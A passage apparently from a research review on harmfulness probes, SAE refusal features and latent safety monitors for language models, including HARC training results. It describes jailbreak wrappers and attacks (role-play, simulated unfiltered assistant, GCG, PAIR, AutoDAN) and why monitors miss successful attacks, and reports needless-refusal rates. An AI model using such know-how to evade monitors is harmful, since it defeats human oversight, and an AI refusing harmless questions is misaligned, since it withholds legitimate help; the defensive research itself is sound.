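The cleaned prompts may also have been unusually difficult. The cleaning instructions called for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, which can produce unnatural sentences. If some cleaned test prompts were copies of malicious training prompts with a word or two changed, the probes might have flagged them because of that similarity.

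Trigger words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a computer process. In a separate comparison, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score highly on these datasets without representing harm, as was also true of Luo and colleagues' encoded prompts. The comparison does not prove that the probes also count words.

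Safety training made little difference to how well the probes transferred. On AdvBench, probes caught 33.1% to 46.7% of the prompts on base models, which have had no instruction or safety training, and 34.2% to 43.4% on the corresponding chat models. Because the probes work about equally well on models that were never trained to refuse, they may be detecting something that has little to do with refusal.

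### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Wang and colleagues had three chat models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset. The models could therefore make the distinction that the probes missed. But a model may not compute the same information when it prepares to answer a prompt as when it judges whether the prompt is safe.

David and Fomin tested whether asking the model to classify the prompt makes its activations easier to read. They appended a short instruction after the user's message, read the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discarded it so it wouldn't affect the model's answer. They tested three newer or similar-sized models on 13 benchmarks, always holding out the dataset being tested. The table shows the change in AUROC points compared with adding no instruction, averaged over the nine datasets that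 contain malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify as A or B, with no definitions | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

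The instruction to classify prompts as malicious or benign improved the probes in all three models, but only slightly in Qwen, whose probes already performed well. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91.

Asking the model for a meaningless choice between A and B helped about as much as asking whether the prompt was malicious. This suggests that the instruction doesn't work by making the model judge harm, because the labels would then matter. Mentioning malice improved detection further only at a strict threshold, where the probe may flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format makes the activations easier to read across datasets, and they do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

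A small change in the text around a prompt can make a readout much worse on one group of prompts while improving it on others, even when the average barely changes. Telling Llama to read the message carefully had almost no average effect, but on one dataset the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better?

If SAE features represent single concepts, as researchers hope, a probe could use the ones for dangerous content and ignore those for formatting. Fomin found mixed support for this. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, well below the 0.912 for a probe on the full activations. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had the higher average accuracy, 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the full-activation probe.

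Fomin notes that the Llama result agrees with a March 2025 report by DeepMind's interpretability team on negative results with SAEs, and with a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE probes did worse in 98% of settings. The Gemma result shows that this pattern does not always hold.

Fomin's probes could use any SAE feature that helped them classify the training prompts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) instead selected features by their effect on refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, estimated each one's effect on the first word of a refusal, and confirmed the selection by changing the features and checking how the model's answers changed.

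Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the remaining, category-specific features harm features. Suppressing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activation by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing much larger sets of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. This is good causal evidence that the harm features help activate the refusal features.

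The names indicate only how the sorting rule classified the features. For example, a feature for danger in general would appear in all seven categories, so the rule would label it a refusal feature. The separation resembles Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but the two studies divide the activations differently.

The most influential harm features were closely related to the words that activated them, such as the name of a weapon. This makes them easy to interpret but may also make them fragile, since an attacker can avoid the obvious word. Yeo and colleagues ran a related test using WildJailbreak prompts that disguise a harmful request. They had a language model rewrite each prompt as a blunt request, then measured how much less the features activated on the disguised version.

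| Model | Attack outcome | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Successful | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Successful | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the activation of the refusal features fell much more in successful attacks than in failed ones. The activation of the harm features barely changed in Llama, so a disguised request can get past refusal in that model while most of this activation remains. In Gemma, it fell by about half. These results cover only some of the successful attacks, because Yeo and colleagues kept only the requests that the models refused when asked directly, 38% for Gemma and 42% for Llama.

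### A probe that tracks refusal

Yeo and colleagues also report that refusal features improve classification of unfamiliar adversarial prompts. They trained one probe on the full activations and another on the refusal features alone, using plain harmful and harmless requests. They tested both on plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. They counted a probe as correct if it called a successful jailbreak harmless, because the model had not refused it. The table shows their results converted to the share of prompts that each probe called harmful.

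| Model | Probe input | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Full activations | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random SAE features | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full activations | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random SAE features | 99% | 99% |

The refusal features are better at predicting whether the model will refuse, but a probe built on them is worse at detecting harm. It misses 85% of the successful jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama. A monitor that relied on this probe would tend to miss an attack for the same reason the model failed to refuse it.

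The probe on Llama's full activations, trained only on plain requests, classified 97% of successful jailbreaks as harmful. A probe on random features classified 99% of them as harmful, because it gave nearly every prompt in the test the same label. The test did not measure how often either probe flagged harmless requests in similar disguises, so the 97% could mean that the full-activation probe detects harm or that it flags almost anything.

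### Features that become active when others are removed

These tests assume that researchers can identify the relevant features by looking at which ones are active. Results for the same two models in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) complicate that assumption. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the team searched for a small set of SAE features whose removal would make the model comply. They found 110 distinct features for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 for Gemma 2 2B. Removing the selected sets produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts for Llama and 33% for Gemma.

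About two-thirds of these critical features in each model (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) had been inactive on the prompts. When the researchers removed only the active ones, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, so these features must have become active after the researchers removed the others. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, where one feature that supports refusal takes over when another is removed. Earlier researchers named this pattern the hydra effect. If the removal continued while the model wrote its answer, some of the features might instead have responded to changes in the answer.

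In robustness tests, a feature's activation on ordinary prompts can understate its importance, because the feature may be a backup for others. An attack that suppresses the usual refusal features might activate backups that a monitor does not read. Backups also make ablation experiments harder to interpret. Removing a feature and seeing no change does not show that the feature was irrelevant, because a backup may have replaced it.

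The study did not test whether natural jailbreaks activate the backup features or suppress them along with the rest, so it is unclear whether the redundancy makes refusal more robust. The meaning of the features is also unclear. Some seemed to represent harm or violence, but most had automatically generated descriptions that referred to programming or punctuation. These descriptions may be poor, or removing the features may affect refusal by disrupting more general processing.

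### Marks of a fragile feature

A feature is fragile if its value depends on a prompt's words, format or dataset more than on what the prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues test for dependence on words and format with controls that change one property of a prompt while keeping the request harmless. Dependence on a dataset is harder to see in a single prompt, and Fomin measures it by comparing probes.

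Fomin trains a probe on all the datasets and records the weight, w, that it gives to each SAE feature. He then leaves out one dataset at a time, retrains the probe, and records the new weight, w′. A feature's retention is the lowest value of w′/w:

retention = min over held-out datasets of w′/w

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without one dataset, and 0.1 without another. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all its usefulness to the probe came from the second dataset. A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A negative retention means that removing a dataset switches the feature from evidence of malice to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

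Using a cutoff of 0.5, Fomin classified 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 3.1 8B (28%) as dataset shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma 3 27B. The Llama share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a researcher who checked only that difference would have considered them good features.

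Low retention does not prove that a feature is useless, because several features can carry overlapping information and a new probe may shift weight from one to another. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, since other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular shortcuts cause the poor transfer.

Information about the dataset and about malice also seems to overlap in the activations. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its SAE features 96.6% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, though detection of email injections improved by 21.4 points and detection of InjecAgent's prompts fell by 34.4. Removing random directions barely changed the average. Six other standard methods for improving transfer did not close the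 gap either.

Passing all these checks shows only that a feature is robust to the changes the researchers tried. Attacks optimised against a known readout can still defeat it.

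## Whether a harmfulness score predicts which attacks succeed

A filter can recognise harmful prompts well and still prevent little harm, because models refuse many jailbreak prompts without any help. The filter only makes a difference when it blocks prompts that the model would have answered. Luo and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness score picks out those prompts. It did not on Llama 3.1 8B, where successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones.

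### Reading every prompt at the same place

Some detectors measure a model's attention to certain parts of the prompt. A wrapper adds text and also moves those parts, so either change could affect the score. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues inserted three artificial token vectors into the system section of the chat template, which comes before the user's message. They measured each head's attention to these vectors from the last position in the prompt.

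The inserted vectors come before the request, so they contain no information from it and provide the same reference point for a plain request and its wrapped version. A classifier built from decision trees turns the attention of 20 heads into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and did not adjust it afterwards.

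### Successful attacks score lower than failed ones

The main test used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests described earlier, each in plain form and in one of five wrappers: role-play, a claim of authority, a simulated unfiltered assistant, a compliant opening supplied by the user, or a research pretext. Llama 3.1 8B answered the prompts without the inserted vectors, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

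| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| Harmful-intent AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well after wrapping, but successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 attacks succeeded and 73 failed. When each success was compared with each failure, the success had the higher score in only 22% of the 1,971 pairs (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%). Chance would give about 50%, so it is an unlikely explanation, even with so few successes.

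The reversal also appears on plain prompts, so the wrappers did not create it, although Llama answered only five of those prompts harmfully. When the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, outcome AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252, so the reversal does not depend on which answer was sampled.

Differences between wrappers could produce the same pattern. If role-play lowered scores and also worked more often than the other wrappers, successes would score lower overall even if the score did not predict which role-play prompts succeeded. Subtracting each wrapper's average score raised outcome AUROC to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444), so differences between wrappers explain some of the reversal but probably not all of it. Three of the five wrappers produced only two successes each, too few to examine separately.

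### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues then used the score as a filter. They set one threshold to flag 5% of harmless BeaverTails prompts and another to flag 10%. On a separate sample, the thresholds flagged 5.7% and 11.1%. The table shows the results for the 100 wrapped harmful requests, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Nominal false-positive rate | Successful attacks blocked | Failed attacks blocked | Prompts admitted | Successes among those admitted |
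|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 27 | 0 of 73 | 100 | 27 (27%) |
| 5% | 4 of 27 | 31 of 73 | 65 | 23 (35%) |
| 10% | 8 of 27 | 59 of 73 | 33 | 19 (58%) |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocks 35 harmful prompts. A random 35 would include about nine of the successful attacks, but these include only four. A harmful prompt that gets through the filter is therefore more likely to succeed than an average one from the original 100.

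The filter is still better than nothing, because it reduces harmful answers from 27 to 23. Blocking 35% of prompts at random would also block 35% of harmless prompts. Random blocking at 5.7%, the rate at which the filter blocks harmless prompts, would stop one or two successful attacks, so the filter stops about 2.6 times as many.

Luo and colleagues estimate that 53% of the leakage at this setting comes from requests the filter would have missed in plain form. The reversal accounts for 24%, and the general fall in scores after wrapping accounts for the other 23%. At the 10% setting, the reversal accounts for 53% of the leakage.

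### Other scores, models, attacks and judges

Luo and colleagues tested whether the inserted vectors had caused the reversal by reading attention at the same point in the template without inserting anything. The reversal remained, with an outcome AUROC of 0.149. It also remained when they used rare words in place of the learned vectors (0.195), attention to the whole system section (0.145), or a score comparing the model's tendency towards refusal words and agreement words (0.248). All four measures still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones, with AUROCs from 0.751 to 0.828.

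Fixing the reading point does not prevent a wrapper's tokens from taking some of a head's limited attention. Wrapping reduced the system section's share from 38% to 23%. Correcting for this and retraining the classifier weakened the reversal but did not eliminate it (outcome AUROC 0.351).

Llama Guard's verdict on the prompts had an outcome AUROC of 0.507, but this is weak evidence that a separate safety classifier avoids the reversal. A yes-or-no verdict gives exactly 0.507 if it flags 99 of the 100 prompts and the one it misses is a failed attack. When a verdict is the same for almost every prompt, its AUROC will be close to 0.5 regardless of how it relates to success. A better comparison comes from 350 WildJailbreak prompts, 133 of which succeeded. On these, Llama Guard had an outcome AUROC of 0.625 and the attention score had one of 0.359.

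The next table shows whether the result holds for models other than Llama. Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to two more models and also computed a separate score from each model's attention.

| Model that answered | Successful attacks | Outcome AUROC, Llama's score | Outcome AUROC, Mistral's score | Outcome AUROC, Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.172 |
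| Mistral 7B | 70 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0.163 | 0.190 | 0.078 |

All six intervals for Llama's and Qwen's answers are below 0.5, though Qwen's are based on only ten successes. All three intervals for Mistral include 0.5. Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the plain requests, so the wrappers had little left to change, and Luo and colleagues consider its result uninformative about the effect of attacks. The result does at least mean the reversal may not occur in models that rarely refuse.

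The researchers also tested seven stronger attacks on Llama, with two judges. Besides the attacks described earlier, these included TAP, which explores a tree of rewrites, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a stock of strategies.

| Attack | Requests | Success rate, Llama Guard | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard | Success rate, Qwen3 | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 17% | 0.19 | 9% | 0.26 |
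| AutoDAN | 100 | 34% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50 | 38% | 0.28 | 14% | 0.51 |
| TAP | 50 | 16% | 0.31 | 6% | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 200 | 94% | 0.35 | 26% | 0.54 |
| PAIR | 100 | 52% | 0.48 | 7% | 0.43 |
| Many-shot | 200 | 18% | 0.48 | 18% | 0.49 |

The reversal is clear for GCG and AutoDAN under both judges and doubtful or absent for PAIR and many-shot prompts. This fits measurements by Lin and colleagues, who found that successful and failed prompts were often much farther apart for GCG and AutoDAN than for PAIR. If PAIR's rewriting makes nearly every prompt look less harmful, the score will differ little between successes and failures.

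Six of the 14 intervals in this table are entirely below 0.5, and none is entirely above it. Adding the nine results for different models gives 23 tests, with a pooled outcome AUROC of 0.313. But the tests share 200 underlying requests, and Luo and colleagues calculate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent tests. The researchers also collected just one answer per prompt for the seven attacks, and repeated only two of the attacks on Mistral and Qwen.

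The judges often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. On the five wrappers, Qwen3 accepted only 14 of the 27 successes that Llama Guard had found, yet outcome AUROC was again 0.220. On the seven attacks, agreement among three judges was only 0.21 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this disagreement came from a faulty third judge, which marked about 30% of outright refusals as successes. The researchers left that judge out of their conclusions. No human checked the labels without knowing the scores.

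### The same attention can predict success

The attention data may lack information about success, or training on harmfulness may have led the classifier to use the wrong part of the data. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same kind of attention data but labelled each example by whether the attack had succeeded. On held-out requests, its AUROC for predicting success was 0.930. Reversing the harmfulness score would give only 0.780, so the new classifier did more than reverse that score.

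Like the earlier probes for attack success, which transferred poorly, the new classifier might just be recognising the type of attack. However, it scored 0.930, while a baseline given each wrapper's actual success rate scored about 0.77. With one wrapper held out of training, the new classifier still scored 0.875. On the more varied WildJailbreak prompts, it scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that only counted words.

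These results show that the model's state before it answers contains information about whether it will comply, but the source of that information is less clear. With Qwen3's 14 successes as labels, AUROC fell to 0.883, and the researchers could no longer tell whether the classifier distinguished individual requests or only wrappers.

### Ignored, outweighed or weakened

If a jailbreak left the harm signal intact but the signal did not affect the model's response, the signal would not predict which attacks succeed, and outcome AUROC should be close to 0.5. Mistral's results fit this, but Llama's and Qwen's do not. This is an inference from the figures, not a conclusion Luo and colleagues draw.

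A value below 0.5 can occur even when the attack leaves the harm signal unchanged. In the simple model used earlier, the model refuses only if the harm signal h exceeds the competing signal t by more than 0.5. Suppose two harmful requests have h at 1.2 and 2.4, and a wrapper raises t from 0 to 1.5 without changing h. The differences h − t become −0.3 and 0.9, so the model answers the first request, which has the lower harm score, and refuses the second. A value below 0.5 is therefore evidence against the explanation that the model ignores the harm signal, but it is consistent with the attack outweighing that signal.

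The size of the fall in the harmfulness score only slightly helped predict which attacks succeeded, though it should help if attacks work by weakening the model's recognition of harm. Among the 95 requests that Llama refused in plain form, 23 succeeded after wrapping. The change in score had an AUROC of 0.421 for predicting these successes, much closer to chance (0.5) than the wrapped score's 0.254. Much of the link between low wrapped scores and success may therefore come from differences between requests that existed before wrapping. Wrapping probably contributes too, because low wrapped scores still went with success after the researchers controlled for the plain score and the type of wrapper.

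Luo and colleagues propose a decoupling hypothesis, in which wrapping weakens the features that the harmfulness score relies on and separately changes the processes that control compliance. This would explain why scores fell while harmful answers became more common. By itself, it does not explain why successful attacks scored lower than failed ones among the wrapped prompts. If the two changes varied independently from prompt to prompt, the score would again be a poor predictor of which attacks succeed.

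All of this is compatible with evidence that a signal survives successful attacks, such as the attention heads that stay active. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that adapt how much computation they use, reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts received harmful answers although an internal signal had already marked them as dangerous. The signal can be above its threshold in all 62 cases and still be lower than in the prompts the model refused.

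### Milder requests or milder wording

A less worrying explanation is that the model answers low-scoring requests because they are less harmful. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this by writing each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording while keeping the aim the same. Over eight attempts at each version, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

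The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Two automated graders, judging against the original request, agreed that the model gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of them. For the same 344 requests, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token was 3.8 standard deviations lower for the answered version than for the blunt one. So the score and the refusals both depended on how openly a request stated its aim. Because the aim did not change, most of the drop in score and refusals cannot be explained by the softer requests being less harmful.

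A monitor can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well and still miss most of the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless user prompts. One monitor, a linear probe, had an AUROC of 0.91 for separating harmful requests from harmless ones. On the indirect requests, it caught 67% of those that the model refused but only 21% of those that the model answered. It is still unknown whether a lower probe reading causes the model to comply, because Karne changed the wording of the requests and did not directly change the model's harm signal.

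### A harmfulness score that partly measures refusal

Another explanation is that the score partly reflects the model's decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined this in 15 open models. They used Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on their harmfulness reading, to compare scores for harmful prompts that a model refused and harmful prompts that it answered.

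At the last instruction token, the refused prompt had the higher Latent Guard score in 71% of pairs. A text classifier with no access to the model reached 62%, so part of the pattern must come from the wording. Among prompts that other models refused equally often, Latent Guard's figure fell to 59%. At the end of the chat template, the refused prompt had the higher score in 90% of pairs before this control and 76% after it, so the score there follows the particular model's decision much more closely.

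Mishra and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of models. For models A and B, they kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered, and calculated

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals, and π_B is the same for B. If the two scores were identical, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, and Π would be 0. The median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the end of the template.

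Luo and colleagues measured attention from the last position in the prompt, so their harmfulness score may partly track a refusal that is already forming. That would make the score lower when an attack succeeds. Their score based on words of refusal and agreement shows about the same reversal, which fits this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because Latent Guard uses activations rather than attention.

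A monitor that follows the refusal decision can appear to outperform the model's own refusals when some of those refusals go uncounted. On a set of reworded prompts, the median model refused 32% of the harmful ones. With the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 23% when read at the last instruction token and 44% when read at the end of the template. But Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and when they audited 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. The model had refused some of the extra prompts that Latent Guard caught, using wording that the search missed.

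### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A harmfulness score can also become less reliable at its original task, recognising harm. Luo and colleagues tested ranking, calibration and threshold transfer separately. Ranking is good if harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Calibration is good if the scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of prompts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. A threshold transfers if a cutoff chosen on familiar data still works well on new data.

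These tests used all the model's heads and applied each change to both harmful and harmless prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual share of harmful prompts, so lower is better. The last column uses a new threshold chosen from a labelled sample of the new prompts.

| Prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
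| Familiar data | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

On WildJailbreak, the score still ranks most pairs correctly, but its values are badly wrong as probabilities, and a threshold chosen on familiar data works poorly. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. The F1 figures somewhat exaggerate the threshold's failure, because F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts. With the two classes weighted equally, the threshold chosen on familiar data gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. The gap was much larger for the score based on refusal and agreement words (0.420 against 0.725).

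Recalibrating the score can reduce its calibration error on some prompts and increase it on others. A correction fitted on familiar data reduced the error on that data from 0.045 to 0.009. However, it raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts that had gone through the same translation process but ended up in English, where the uncorrected score was already accurate.

A threshold set on one group of prompts can flag too few or too many in another. Luo and colleagues set a threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless prompts, but on WildJailbreak it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones. A threshold that flagged 1% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would have caught 25% of the harmful ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. With thresholds set to flag 5% of curated instructions, MTK, a detector that compares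 a prompt's activations with stored harmful and harmless examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

Choosing the threshold on real user prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but left some attack prompts undetected. For one suffix attack on Llama 2 7B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the prompts. The missed prompts scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly would have caught them all while raising false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, as opposed to a ranking failure, which no small change of threshold would fix. They counted every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked, so their detection rates do not show how many successful attacks a filter would stop.

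Some changes to prompts destroy the score's ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones. The text encodings described earlier did this to Llama's score when Luo and colleagues encoded the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones. Four other models gave the same result, with average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51. Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can then separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

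None of these tests used attacks designed to fool the score. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests such attacks against an activation probe that separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. At its chosen threshold, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 adaptively attacked prompts.

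## Training and monitoring that tie recognition to refusal

A harm signal that survives a jailbreak prevents harmful output only if something acts on it. Developers can train the model to refuse when the signal appears, or run a separate monitor that detects the signal and blocks the exchange regardless of how the model would have responded. Researchers have tried both. Google now uses such monitors in Gemini, and Anthropic has tested one on real traffic.

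### How HARC trains the two signals together

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) after finding that a successful jailbreak can leave the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, or the reverse. They reasoned that if both signals always rose together on harmful requests, an attack would have to suppress both.

During training, they measure the cosine similarity between the activations at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction (p_harm), and between the activations at the end of the template and the refusal direction (p_ref). For a harmful prompt, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

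L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

with m set to 0.5. This is a hinge loss. Each term is zero once its similarity reaches 0.5 and grows as the similarity falls below that. For a harmless prompt the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive similarity. A matching pair of losses covers the answer, using the average activations over its first 32 tokens and the answer-side directions.

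The training objective has two more terms. One rewards the model for writing refusals to harmful requests. The other protects general ability by penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and it has ten times the weight of the others. The researchers apply the coupling losses at a few late layers, where the two directions are most distinct, and recompute the directions regularly because training shifts the activations.

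The formula does not compare the two signals. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. If both are 0.3, it is 0.2 + 0.2, which is also 0.4. The loss is therefore no higher for a mismatch than for two equally weak signals, and any coupling must come from raising both signals on the same prompts. Some coupling did emerge after training. The two directions were more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them, and persona and PAIR prompts moved towards plain harmful ones. But the researchers did not remove the harmfulness direction from a trained model to see whether refusals fell, so they have not shown that refusal now depends on the harm signal.

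### How much the coupling contributes

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on 100 harmful requests for each of four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, a persuasion attack called PAP, and DeepInception, which sets the request inside layers of fiction. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The main text calls the results attack success rates, but the appendix defines them as the average rating minus 1, divided by 4. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully compliant and the rest were refusals, or that every answer was a 2, the rating for warnings and general remarks.

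The table gives these scores and the share of prompts refused in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Each cell shows the result for Llama 3.1 8B, then Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Mean of four attacks | CodeAttack alone | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 / 0.632 | 0.350 / 0.417 | 10.9% / 9.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.157 / 0.257 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 23.9% / 33.9% |
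| Preference training | 0.067 / 0.324 | 0.157 / 0.397 | 48.8% / 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 / 0.509 | 0.277 / 0.392 | 11.3% / 5.7% |
| HARC | 0.092 / 0.133 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 3.5% / 2.6% |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 / 0.260 | 0.060 / 0.190 | 10.0% / 5.7% |

HARC offers the best balance in the table. It lowered the attack scores a lot, made both models refuse fewer harmless XSTest questions than before, and barely changed their average scores on tests of general ability. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reached a lower attack score on Llama, but the model then refused almost half the harmless questions. This comparison is loose because preference training used a different dataset and far fewer training steps. Adding preference training to HARC helped on Llama but almost doubled the mean attack score on Qwen.

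Zou and colleagues introduced an older method, circuit breakers, in 2024. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful content move away from their usual values, which disrupts the harmful answer without relying on the model to refuse. Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers for their comparison, but on Qwen the method worked only partly even after they adjusted its settings, so the 0.509 figure may understate the method's effectiveness.

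Plain fine-tuning used the same data as HARC but lacked both the coupling losses and the term that protects general ability, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the coupling losses. The researchers also ran a fairer test that removed only the coupling losses, but they ran it on just three of the attacks, leaving out DeepInception.

| Training | Mean of three attacks | Needless refusals |
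|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 / 0.631 | 10.9% / 9.1% |
| HARC without coupling | 0.233 / 0.400 | 6.5% / 9.6% |
| Coupling in the prompt only | 0.120 / 0.147 | 3.9% / 5.7% |
| Coupling in the answer only | 0.113 / 0.217 | 7.8% / 10.4% |
| Coupling in both | 0.120 / 0.173 | 3.5% / 2.6% |

Coupling roughly halves the attack score that remains after the other training. It accounts for about 30% of HARC's total improvement over the original model on Llama and about half on Qwen. The rest comes from ordinary refusal training with protection for general ability.

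The case for coupling at both positions is weaker. On Llama, coupling at either position alone worked about as well against attacks as coupling at both, and on Qwen, coupling in the prompt alone worked slightly better. Coupling at both positions gave the fewest needless refusals, but its advantage over prompt-only coupling on Llama is about one question. These comparisons also rest on single training runs. The researchers repeated only the full method, three times, with similar results.

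### Code obfuscation, larger models and later fine-tuning

Training helped least against CodeAttack, where the score fell from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama. CodeAttack's prompts looked much like harmless ones both before and after training. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal but cannot create one.

This is plausible, but one part of their explanation is doubtful. They argue that the coupling loss provides almost no training signal when activations are nearly perpendicular to the two directions, but for a cosine similarity, the push towards a direction is strongest when the activations are perpendicular to it. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, so the model learned to refuse in response to signals that those prompts do not produce.

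The coupling still helped, lowering the CodeAttack score from 0.390 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.490 to 0.340 on Qwen compared with the same training without it.

The method also worked on larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the mean score for the four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and the CodeAttack score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. On Qwen2.5 72B, the mean fell from 0.523 to 0.148. But at this size, needless refusals on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen. The researchers did not train large models without the coupling losses, so it is unknown how much those losses contributed to the improvement at this scale.

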